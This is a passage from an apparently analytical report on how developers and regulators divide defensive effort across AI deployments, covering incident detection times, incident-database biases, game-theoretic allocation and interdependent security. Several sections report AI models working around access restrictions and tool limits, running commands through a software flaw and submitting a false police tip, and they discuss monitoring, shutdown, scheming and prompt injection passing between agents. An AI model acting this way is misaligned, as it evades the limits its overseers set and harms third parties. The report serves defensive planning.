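Laszka and colleagues built the first game-theoretic model of this problem, according to *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019). In their model, the defender ranks alert types before knowing how many alerts will arrive, and finishes one type before starting the next. Yan and colleagues later let the defender cap the effort spent on each type. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) is about audits of sensitive databases. In it, attackers weigh what they could gain against the chance and consequences of detection, so a good audit policy may also deter some of them.

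Caps matter because attackers can trigger false alerts on purpose. If an attacker in the example adds ten harmless medical alerts a day, the reviewer still covers 37.5% of the coding alerts with caps in place. But coverage of the medical alerts falls to about 31%, and the expected loss from an attack there rises to 6.88. A team facing such floods needs a quick way to discard duplicates as well as a random rota.

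A fixed rule can't adapt to a growing backlog. *SAC-AP* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to find policies that depend on how many alerts of each type are waiting, and lets the defender randomise among these policies. In this model the attacker also sees the backlog, which is a cautious assumption for an AI company because outsiders rarely know how many alerts its reviewers have left unread.

### Detection and repair times in AI cloud services

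The best figures on detection and repair come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024.

| Measure | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
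| Incidents reported by people instead of monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (Microsoft's own units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The AI incidents took about 72% longer to bring under control. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to immature monitoring, because many of the services were still in development or preview. They also found that false alarms delayed work on real incidents. Incidents with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner, though such guides probably exist mainly for familiar problems, which are easier to solve anyway.

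Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Monitors detected 115 of them (74%) before a customer complained. Mitigation was often slow, taking more than about 32 hours for a quarter of incidents in April and more than about 49 hours for a quarter in May. In 75 incidents engineers only watched, and many of these problems cleared up by themselves, but they still took up staff time.

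If monitors miss 26% of incidents, as in this sample, holding back all four units in the running example leaves an expected loss of 1.84, while holding back two leaves 1.48. If they miss 38.3%, the rate Chen and colleagues found, holding back all four leaves 2.53, more than the 2 from placing everything in advance, while holding back one leaves 1.73. These figures somewhat understate the value of reserves, since customers eventually reported the incidents that monitors missed. But a delay of a day or two can remove most of the benefit of responding.

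A reserve works best when incidents are separate. One result in its favour is that about 96% of the incidents Ranganathan and colleagues studied affected only one endpoint, an address through which customers reach a model.

Most of these incidents were reliability failures, such as timeouts, crashes and faulty hardware. About 74% of the incidents in the 2025 sample produced the standard error code for a server failure, which a monitor can easily count. A wrong dose is harder to detect because it looks like any other answer. Of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 14.5% involved invalid output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. Users often had to report such problems. Monitoring therefore probably misses harmful answers at a higher rate than the overall figure in either study.

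Stopping an incident also doesn't always remove its cause. Engineers fixed the code in only 7.6% of the incidents in that closer analysis, because measures such as returning to an earlier version restored the service sooner. A developer that counts all its responders' time as available for the next incident overlooks the repairs they still have to make.

### Slow detection and fast shutdown

AI developers have recently published cases of harmful behaviour that show how long detection can take. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around access restrictions, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world effects.

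Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The 81 days between those dates include both the time taken to notice the tip and the time taken to report it. The police complained of a two-month delay and called it unacceptable. Legal reporting duties could shorten only the time between noticing an incident and reporting it.

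OpenAI has concentrated on stopping a model quickly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes its safeguards from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report on these measures, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Training runs without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

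An automatic stop is valuable because the 35 seconds a halt takes begin only when someone orders it. In the Philadelphia case, nobody was ready to give the order, so a 35-second halt would have been no better than one that took an hour. Even an immediate order might have come too late, because submitting a form takes only a moment. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson from the cyber incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and lists monitoring that can intervene in real time among the further layers it needed.

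### When detection should get nothing

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve and present their views as their own, prove that a defender of financial AI agents should sometimes spend nothing on detection. They distinguish reversible harm, such as an outage, from irreversible harm, such as stolen data or a transfer that nobody can recover. The defender divides a budget B between detection, S, and prevention, B − S. The total risk is

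be^(−S) + λ(1 + δS)e^(−2(B − S)).

The first term is reversible harm, which starts at b and shrinks as detection increases. The second is irreversible harm, which grows with the attacker's capability, λ. The exponent contains a 2 because prevention reduces irreversible harm in two ways. It removes dangerous actions from the agent's reach, and it makes an attack less rewarding. Detection increases irreversible harm at a rate δ, because attackers move their effort to channels the defender can't watch.

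The best detection budget is zero whenever capability λ is at least be^(2B)/(2 + δ). If B, b and δ all equal 1, this threshold is 2.46. At one and a half times that capability, spending everything on prevention leaves a risk of 1.50, while splitting the budget evenly between prevention and detection leaves 2.65.

λe^(−2B) is the irreversible harm that remains even if the whole budget goes to prevention. With δ = 1, detection gets nothing if this remainder is at least a third of the reversible harm. The shopping chatbot got no effort for the same reason, since a unit of effort prevented more harm elsewhere. A larger budget can make detection worth funding again, because doubling B raises the threshold for λ from 2.46 to 18.2. The result holds even if attackers don't switch channels (δ = 0), which raises the original threshold only to 3.69.

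Nagaraj and Lee checked the threshold by minimising the same formula numerically. This confirms the algebra but does not test the assumptions. They state that none of their numbers comes from real deployments.

The argument about switching channels is weaker than it first appears. In the illustration, the attacker has a fixed amount of effort. As detection spending rises from zero to four, the share of effort going to the undetectable channel rises from 14% to almost 100%, and harm through that channel rises from 0.15 to 0.40. But by the same formulas, harm through the detectable channel falls from 0.93 to almost nothing, so total harm falls from 1.08 to 0.40. Detection makes matters worse in this illustration only if a unit of irreversible harm, from the undetectable channel, counts for more than about 3.7 units of reversible harm from the detectable one. An attacker who can take their effort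 elsewhere might also attack less when detection improves.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue for prevention on the grounds that monitoring has to keep up with attackers year after year. In their model, the total cost of doing so is proportional to 1/(r − g), where r is the rate at which the defender discounts future costs and g is the growth rate of the attacker's capability. If r is 25%, monitoring costs five times as much in total when capability grows by 20% a year as when it doesn't grow. Removing a dangerous permission costs the same in both cases. However, the calculation keeps the price of monitoring constant, so the gap would be smaller if monitoring became cheaper as attackers improved. Prevention may also have recurring costs, because developers keep adding tools to their agents and each new tool may bring a new permission to remove.

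The most important assumption is that detection can't stop irreversible harm, because the action is over before anyone can react. If a unit of detection reduced irreversible harm as much as a unit of prevention does, the threshold would triple to 7.39. If a unit of detection reduced that harm to 5% of its previous level, compared with about 14% for a unit of prevention, some of the budget should always go to detection.

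Part of the disagreement is about definitions. When a check holds a large payment until somebody confirms it, Nagaraj and Lee call that prevention, while many developers would call it monitoring. A developer can therefore accept the theorem and still pay for reviewers, as long as the reviewers see irreversible actions before the agent takes them. A reviewer who had to approve forms could have stopped the false tip in Philadelphia, but one who read the log that evening could only have warned the police sooner.

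## How recorded AI harm is distributed

The allocation models need estimates of how much harm each failure would cause, how often it happens and how much of the harm comes from attackers. A defender without good internal data would probably look for these numbers in public databases of AI incidents. The databases contain thousands of real cases, but they don't supply any of the three numbers in a form the models can use.

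### How a failure gets into a database

Most research on AI incidents draws on three public collections. Editors of the AI Incident Database group news reports and contributions from the public into incidents. The AIAAIC Repository also selects its cases individually. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor clusters news reports, which produces many more entries and more duplicates. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the three in *Whose Risks Count?* and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor.

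A failure usually reaches these collections only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and tells a journalist who thinks it is worth a story. A patient who takes a wrong dose on the AI medical assistant's advice may blame the nurse. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched X for reports of deceptive AI behaviour, notes that programmers who see a coding agent misbehave at work often can't publish the transcript because it is confidential. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that only developers' internal monitoring data could show by how much.

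Companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%).

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes existing legal duties to report AI incidents as narrow and fragmented. The EU requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. California's law applies to a handful of leading developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. New York will have a similar law from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports.

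Even aviation, which has long-standing international rules for investigating accidents, has incomplete records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. It also cites research showing that news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer. An increase in news stories about AI failures is therefore weak evidence that AI is failing more often.

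It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. Six described individual cases, while others summarised harm across whole platforms. Together, the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 people or conversations.

In *RiskNet*, a newer and much larger collection, the number of incidents depends heavily on the rule for merging reports. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, adding a report to a group only if it matched every report already there. A looser rule, which needed only a chain of matches, put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. The strict rule overcounts incidents. In a test, it split 351 known incidents into 476, so the real number in RiskNet may be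 closer to 40,000.

### Reporting, use and risk

The number of recorded incidents can rise because people report more of them, because people use AI more, or because each use has become more dangerous. Only the last raises the hazard rate in the allocation models. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these three causes in their study of chatbots and self-harm in the United States.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
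|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share of these conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of database entries rose sixfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two, the researchers estimate a 59% chance that conversations became safer as use grew and a 10% chance that they became more dangerous. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

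Comparing companies by their incident counts can mislead when their products get different amounts of use. Suppose one company's chatbot has 400 recorded incidents in a billion conversations, and another's has 40 in 20 million. The second has a tenth as many recorded incidents but five times as many per conversation. A defender who wants to reduce total harm needs to know both the rate and the amount of use, but companies seldom publish usage figures for individual products.

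Companies' own published counts also depend on how hard they look for harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that figures such as Anthropic's account bans partly reflect its investment in detection. Using such counts to assign reviewers can perpetuate a poor allocation. Suppose two products each have 100 harmful events a month, and reviewers catch 60 in the first and 20 in the second because the first has three times as many reviewers. A manager who divides next month's reviewers according to these counts will give the first product three quarters of them, the same share as before, and will repeat the mistake every month.

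*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests calculating how far missing incidents could change a conclusion. Suppose a database contains 100 medical incidents and 300 coding incidents, but captures only one in ten of all incidents. The 3,600 missing incidents could be all medical or all coding, so the true medical share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 92.5%, a range too wide to guide an allocation.

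The same paper also proposes the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a difference. If one group's harm rate is three times another's, the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. This can make the difference look more robust than it is, because the E-value is designed for hidden causes of harm and doesn't account for uneven reporting. If journalists cover one kind of failure three times as readily, that alone explains a threefold difference in the recorded rates. The paper's most useful advice for a defender is to work with the organisations that run the systems and obtain their audit data, ideally with logs of failures that someone caught before they did harm.

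### Why five firms dominate the matched incidents

Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings. Much of this concentration comes from how they chose the sample, which makes the figure less useful to a regulator with few inspectors.

The study examined whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause, so it covered only companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection, 6,771 involved no such company. OpenAI was not in the sample, but it had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A regulator who assigned inspectors in proportion to the incidents matched to sampled companies would send three quarters of them to five firms and none to OpenAI. Those five firms' matched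 incidents, about 1,445, make up only 16% of the full collection.

The five also have huge numbers of users, and Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. Without usage figures, nobody can tell how much of the concentration comes from each of size, publicity and weak safeguards.

The study linked each incident to the organisations that provided or deployed the system, but not to the supplier of a general-purpose model inside it. If a hospital's assistant fails because of a flaw in the underlying model, the incident is linked to the hospital and its software vendor. The links therefore can't show how often one shared weakness causes failures at several deployments.

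Securities filings don't supply the missing values either. For half of the matched incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Companies have to disclose what matters to their investors, and investors may not lose money when the public is harmed.

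### Attackers and accidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds categories and severity ratings to incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of 10 June 2026.

| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
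| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

The 38% covers malicious actors who use AI against other people, for instance to run scams or spread disinformation, so it can't be used as the share of attackers in a security game. The classification puts attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, along with ordinary leaks. A fraudster who wants a fake video may well look for the video generator with the weakest safeguards, so the developer of a video generator should treat him as a strategic attacker. But the hospital's reviewers can't stop him, and the hospital shouldn't plan its defence around such cases.

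RiskNet shows a similar distribution using different sources. About two thirds of its event reports come from one licensed collection of Chinese news. Its most common label is a lack of capability or robustness (19.8%), followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18.2%), and fraud and manipulation (11.8%). Security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them make up 9.1%. The similarity is some evidence that the MIT figures don't just reflect English-language news coverage, though journalists chose what to cover in both languages. The labels are also unreliable for single cases. In tests, the model that assigned them correctly identified whether harm was intentional 78% of the time, and which of four risk levels applied only 54% of the time.

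The choice between the hazard plan and the adversary plan can depend on which failures go unrecorded. When the coding agent was hard to protect, the hazard plan was better only if a strike was more than 89% likely to be accidental. If malicious actors in the MIT data stood for attacks and system failures stood for accidents, 36% would be accidental, and the adversary plan would be clearly better. But if accidents are 15 times less likely than attacks to be recorded, their true share is just over 89%, and the hazard plan is better.

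A factor of 15 is quite possible, because a wrong answer from a shopping chatbot rarely makes the news. But attacks also go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers don't disclose their attacks and that failed attacks go unreported. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### What severity ratings can show

Each incident in the MIT tracker has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are at level 1 and 10 are at level 5.

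The scale is ordinal, so it ranks level 5 as worse than level 4 but doesn't define how much worse. The distribution across levels therefore can't show whether harm follows a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by a constant factor and a few huge events can make up much of the total. Fitting a power law would require losses measured in amounts, such as dollars or deaths.

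The missing amounts matter for allocation. If a level 5 loss is 100 times a level 1 loss, the 1,166 smallest cases together outweigh the ten largest. If it is 1,000 times as large, the ten largest outweigh the 1,166 smallest by more than eight to one. The two groups' total losses are equal when the ratio is about 117.

Level 1 probably means little or no loss in most cases. One of the tracker's sample entries is a 2018 system failure that harmed airline passengers and crew. It is rated 4 for direct physical harm and 1 for both malicious content and privacy, which suggests that annotators often use 1 when a kind of harm is hardly present. Many of the 1,166 incidents may therefore have had nothing to do with money.

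Giudici and colleagues avoid assigning amounts to the severity levels by measuring concentration, or how unevenly incidents are spread across them. Environmental harm has the highest value on their main index (0.46) and malicious content the lowest (0.36). The index is high when most incidents have the same rating, whichever rating that is, so a high value alone is not a reason to move effort to environmental harm. On a separate measure of how far direct ratings lean towards the severe end, malicious content ranks first and environmental harm last. Giudici and colleagues say that the concentrated categories may deserve a closer look, but that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity, more frequent harm or more people affected.

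The number of news reports per incident in RiskNet approximately follows a power law. Its exponent of about 2.53 means that incidents with twice as many reports are about six times as rare. About 30% of incidents have a single report, while the most heavily covered has 151. Report counts measure media attention, which can differ greatly from harm. Allmendinger and colleagues give two cases involving Alphabet from November 2024. In one, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The chatbot's message is easier to write a headline about, but the search change may have affected far more people.

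### Slow harms and unreleased models

Some harms never produce an event a journalist could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that it probably undercounts dependence on chatbots, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems. Every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the platforms for harms this private or widespread.

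Slow harms also affect how a defender should divide effort between prevention and response. Responders held in reserve can't do much about a dependence that develops over two years, because no alert goes off when it begins. If such harms make up a large part of the total, more of the budget should go into the product's design and regular checks on its users.

Public databases also contain little information about models that developers use only internally. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic had not released its most capable model. The research group METR has tried to examine internal use directly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which participated.

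Outsiders mostly depend on developers to look for incidents and publish what they find. Anthropic found four break-ins by searching its transcripts. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. A database could fairly list them as four incidents, but defenders should treat them largely as one flaw to repair.

### One catastrophe against 2,000 incidents

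The most serious gap in incident records is that they omit catastrophes that have not happened yet. Suppose a database records 2,000 incidents a year with an average loss of $10,000, for a total of $20 million. If a catastrophe costing $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected loss is $100 million a year, five times the total for the recorded incidents.

A defender has four units of effort, and each unit halves the expected loss from either the everyday incidents or the catastrophe. There are 2,000 everyday incidents on record and no catastrophes, so a defender who allocates effort by count puts all four units into everyday incidents.

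| Plan | Everyday incidents | Catastrophe | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By recorded count (4 and 0 units) | $1.25 million | $100 million | $101.25 million |
| By marginal return (1 and 3 units) | $10 million | $12.5 million | $22.5 million |

The greedy rule reverses the allocation. It gives the same split even if each unit removes only a tenth of the catastrophe's risk, but the total expected loss is then $82.9 million.

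But the answer depends on the one-in-1,000 figure. If the yearly chance is one in 100,000, the catastrophe's expected loss is only $1 million, and the plan based on counts is right. The catastrophe should get its first unit of effort if its yearly chance is above one in 40,000. Incident records can't show whether the chance is above that threshold, because a decade without a catastrophe has a 99% probability at a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and a 99.99% probability at one in 100,000.

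Developers therefore have to argue from what they know about their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It argues, for example, that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that harm from some kinds of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Such phrases are hard to turn into numbers for allocating effort. A catastrophe that required three independent protections to fail would have a one in 1,000 chance if each failed 10% of the time, but about a one in 37 chance if each failed 30% of the time. Anthropic also lists reasons its assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

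Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

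If the risk of a catastrophe is low because models have limited capability, the estimate may not hold for the next model. A defender should estimate that risk again whenever a more capable model comes into use, but can reuse last year's failure rate for a problem such as an outdated dosage table.

The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR later had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Evaluators with extensive private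 data may therefore still disagree with a developer about how close a danger is.

Allocation needs a more precise estimate than "low", because one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 are both low and lead to opposite plans. A defender can at least work out the threshold, as in the example, and ask evaluators whether they are confident that the chance is below it. If they aren't, it is worth putting one unit of effort into preventing the catastrophe, because this raises the expected loss from everyday incidents by only $1.25 million.

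### The models' assumptions and the evidence

The table sets the main assumptions of the allocation models against the evidence from incident records, tests and company data.

| Assumption | Evidence | How an error shifts effort |
|---|---|---|
| The defender knows the loss from each failure | The ratings that Giudici and colleagues analysed rank harms without giving amounts | Undervaluing severe losses moves effort to frequent, minor failures |
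| The defender knows how often each deployment fails | Counts also rise with use and reporting, as Mengesha and colleagues show | Popular and closely watched products get too much effort |
| The defender knows the share of harm due to attackers | Malicious actors make up 38% of the MIT incidents, but the category covers misuse of AI, and many accidents go unrecorded | Overestimating attacks can draw effort to deployments where it achieves little, while underestimating them leaves attractive targets exposed |
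| Deployments are separate targets | Many prompt injection attacks worked on several models, and Allmendinger and colleagues did not link incidents to the underlying model | Local safeguards get too much effort and shared ones too little |
| Losses add up | The MIT tracker rates each incident on its own, so it can't show whether simultaneous failures cost extra | If they do, shared safeguards and backup systems get too little |
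| Each further unit of effort achieves less | Monitoring may achieve nothing until it is fully set up, and a red team may stop finding flaws because it repeats its methods | Effort is spread too thinly over unfinished safeguards, or stays with a team that has run out of ideas |
| The defender knows what attackers can do | Attackers don't publish their budgets, and failed attacks rarely enter the records | A fixed plan that just matches the expected attack can collapse against a slightly stronger one |
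| Monitors notice incidents in time | In two studies of Microsoft's AI services, monitors missed 26% and 38% of incidents | Too much effort waits in reserve and too little goes into prevention |
| One defender controls the whole budget | Developers, deployers and regulators each control only part of it | Some deployments get duplicate checks while others get none |

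## Regulators and developers who defend separately

A single defender would place the four units of effort in the running example wherever they prevent the most harm. A developer counts only the losses it bears itself. Suppose a failure of the medical assistant still causes a loss of 10, but the developer bears only 2 and patients and the hospital bear the rest. The developer bears the full loss of 6 from the coding agent and the full loss of 2 from the shopping chatbot.

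The developer then applies the greedy rule to losses of 2, 6 and 2, and allocates 1, 2 and 1 units respectively. The total expected loss to everyone is 5 + 1.5 + 1 = 7.5, compared with 6 under the best plan.

If a regulator adds a fifth unit to the medical assistant, the total loss falls by only 0.75, to 6.75. The unit would save 2.5 if the developer kept its own allocation unchanged, but once the regulator covers the assistant, the developer does better to move its own unit from there to the coding agent. Making the developer pay for the whole medical loss would reduce the total loss to 6 without the regulator's unit, because the developer would then choose 2, 2, 0 itself.

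### When one company's security depends on another's

Companies can also endanger each other. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with airlines that screen their own passengers' bags but have no time to recheck bags from connecting flights. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 entered the system in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. Two companies whose AI agents exchange documents face a similar risk, because an attacker who gets hidden instructions into one agent may reach the other through it.

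Let p be the chance that a direct attack harms an unprotected company, q the chance that harm arrives through an unprotected partner, L the loss and c the cost of protection. Protection stops every direct attack but not harm that arrives through the partner. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. The table shows one company's expected cost.

| | Partner protects itself | Partner does not |
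|---|---|---|
| Company protects itself | 185 | 285 |
| Company does not | 200 | 280 |

If the partner protects itself, protection saves the company pL = 200, which is more than its cost of c = 185. If the partner doesn't, protection saves only p(1 − q)L = 180, which is less than its cost, because one time in ten the same loss would have come through the partner anyway. Whenever c is between these two values, there are two equilibria. Either both companies protect themselves and pay 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. A company that expects its partner to do nothing will do nothing too, although both would be better off if both protected themselves.

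A small incentive is enough to solve the problem. Any fine above 5 for unprotected companies makes protection the better choice whatever the partner does, so nobody ends up paying it. A subsidy of the same size would have the same effect, but the government would have to pay it. An industry association could also solve the problem by refusing to let its members deal with unprotected companies.

When protection costs between 200 and 280, the companies need a stronger incentive. Both would be better off if both protected themselves, but each would rather leave it to the other. At a cost of 250, the fine has to exceed 70. Liability could replace the fine, because a company that had to pay for harm it passed on would protect itself at any cost below (p + q)L = 300. But someone has to prove where the harm came from, and that took months of forensic work after Lockerbie.

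The two equilibria depend on the assumption that the loss can happen only once. That assumption fits a stolen customer database, since a second theft of the same records adds little harm. If each failure harmed different patients, the losses would add up, and protection would save 200 whatever the partner did. Companies would no longer wait for each other, though they would still ignore the harm they passed on.

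Adding more companies lowers the value of being the only one protected against a computer virus, but not against a bomb. A bomb explodes only once, so with ten airlines that value is still 180.9. A virus can infect every computer on a network, so with ten connected companies and the same p and q, the value falls to p(1 − q)⁹L, or about 77, and it approaches zero as the network grows. Hidden instructions can spread by copying, so connected AI agents are probably more like the computer network.

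A regulator may not need to persuade every company, though. In *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, Heal and Kunreuther characterise the smallest group of companies whose protection would lead all the others to follow, and show that it is also the cheapest such group. In the ten-company network, suppose protection costs 100 and is worth 106 to a company with six unprotected partners but only 96 to one with seven. If the regulator gets three companies to protect themselves, each of the other seven has six unprotected partners and will do the same.

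### Displacement and free riding

One company's protection can also make other companies less safe. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who picks one of n identical houses at random, so each has a 1/n chance of a break-in. If one house displays a burglar alarm, the burglar avoids it, and the chance for each of the others rises to 1/(n − 1).

This displacement can lead to too much protection. Suppose there are ten companies, a successful attack costs 1,000 and visible protection costs 105. At first each company expects to lose 100, so none buys protection. If an insurer forces one company to buy it, each of the other nine expects to lose 111 and has a reason to buy it too. Each purchase raises the risk to the companies still unprotected, until all ten are protected. Together they spend 1,050 to prevent a loss of 1,000, and the attacker may move on to an eleventh company.

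Hidden protection has the opposite problem. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of LoJack, a concealed device for tracing stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each device helps to protect every car in the area. In high-crime areas, the social benefit of an extra unit was up to 15 times its cost, but buyers received less than a tenth of that benefit. Most owners therefore have a reason to free-ride on protection that others pay for.

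AI developers face both problems. FAR.AI's test showed that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others. An attacker blocked by one model can switch to a weaker one, so improving one model's safeguards may move misuse to other models instead of preventing it. But a developer that traces a criminal group and helps the police arrest its members also protects its competitors, so it will probably do less of this than would be best for society. A regulator could reasonably leave visible filters to the developers and pay for the tracing.

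### When giving effort away pays

A defender can sometimes gain by strengthening another defender. Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, study an attacker who fights a separate Blotto game against each of two defenders, neither of whom cares what happens to the other. One defender can first give some of its budget to the other. The attacker sees the gift and then decides how much effort to use in each game.

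*Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2024) gives the following example, with its numbers multiplied by ten here. A hospital has six units of effort to defend many small AI systems worth 12 in total. A bank has ten units to defend systems worth 10, and the attacker has ten units. The table compares no gift with a gift of one unit from the bank to the hospital.

| | No gift | Bank gives one unit |
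|---|---|---|
| Attack effort against the hospital | 8.49 | 8.69 |
| Attack effort against the bank | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Hospital's expected loss | 7.76 | 7.17 |
| Bank's expected loss | 0.757 | 0.725 |

Without the gift, the attacker is much stronger than the hospital, so extra effort there gains the attacker little. The gift strengthens the hospital, which makes extra effort against it more valuable, so the attacker shifts some effort from the bank to the hospital. The bank has less effort left for its own defense but faces a weaker attack, and on balance it gains. A gift above about 1.8 units would leave the bank worse off than no gift.

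Several conditions have to hold. The attacker must see the gift before dividing their effort, since a gift that doesn't move the attack only weakens the giver. The giver must also have the larger budget, both in absolute terms and relative to what it has to protect. For an attacker who outspends the poorer defender but not the richer one, Kovenock and Roberson prove that a gift can help both exactly when

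(X₁ + X₂)/Y > 2√(v₂X₁/(v₁X₂)),

where Y is the attacker's budget, X₁ and v₁ are the poorer defender's budget and total value, and X₂ and v₂ are the richer one's. In the example, the left side is 1.6 and the right side is 1.41. If the hospital's systems were worth 10 and the bank's 12, the right side would be 1.70 and no gift could help both. The condition is stricter for an attacker who outspends both defenders. If their systems are equally valuable, the richer defender then needs more than 5.8 times the poorer one's budget before a gift pays.

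Kovenock and Roberson suggest that this may help explain why the United States sent the Soviet Union billions of dollars in wartime aid without expecting repayment. A bank is less likely to be so generous, because its gain in the example is about 4% and it would have to know the attacker's budget quite well to be sure of any gain. It would also stop giving before the joint loss was as low as it could be. A single defender with all 16 units would split them in proportion to value, giving the hospital 8.7 units, for a joint loss of 6.88 instead of the 7.90 that remains after the one-unit gift. The bank would never agree to give that much, so a regulator who wanted this result would have to compel or pay it.

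Shah and Marden find that defenders can agree much more easily if they can also exchange the targets they protect. In almost every case, some combined transfer of budget and targets benefits both defenders. For AI, a developer might take over running a small clinic's assistant, along with the clinic's security budget and the liability for failures.

### Choosing whom to inspect

Regulators allocate effort too, mainly by choosing whom to inspect. Suppose a regulator can inspect two of the four products below. The numbers are illustrative.

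| Product | Risk tier | Recorded incidents | Expected harm | Share an inspection would prevent | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage assistant | High | 1 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Recruitment tool | High | 0 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Companion chatbot | Low | 2 | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Shopping chatbot | Low | 5 | 5 | 60% | 3 |

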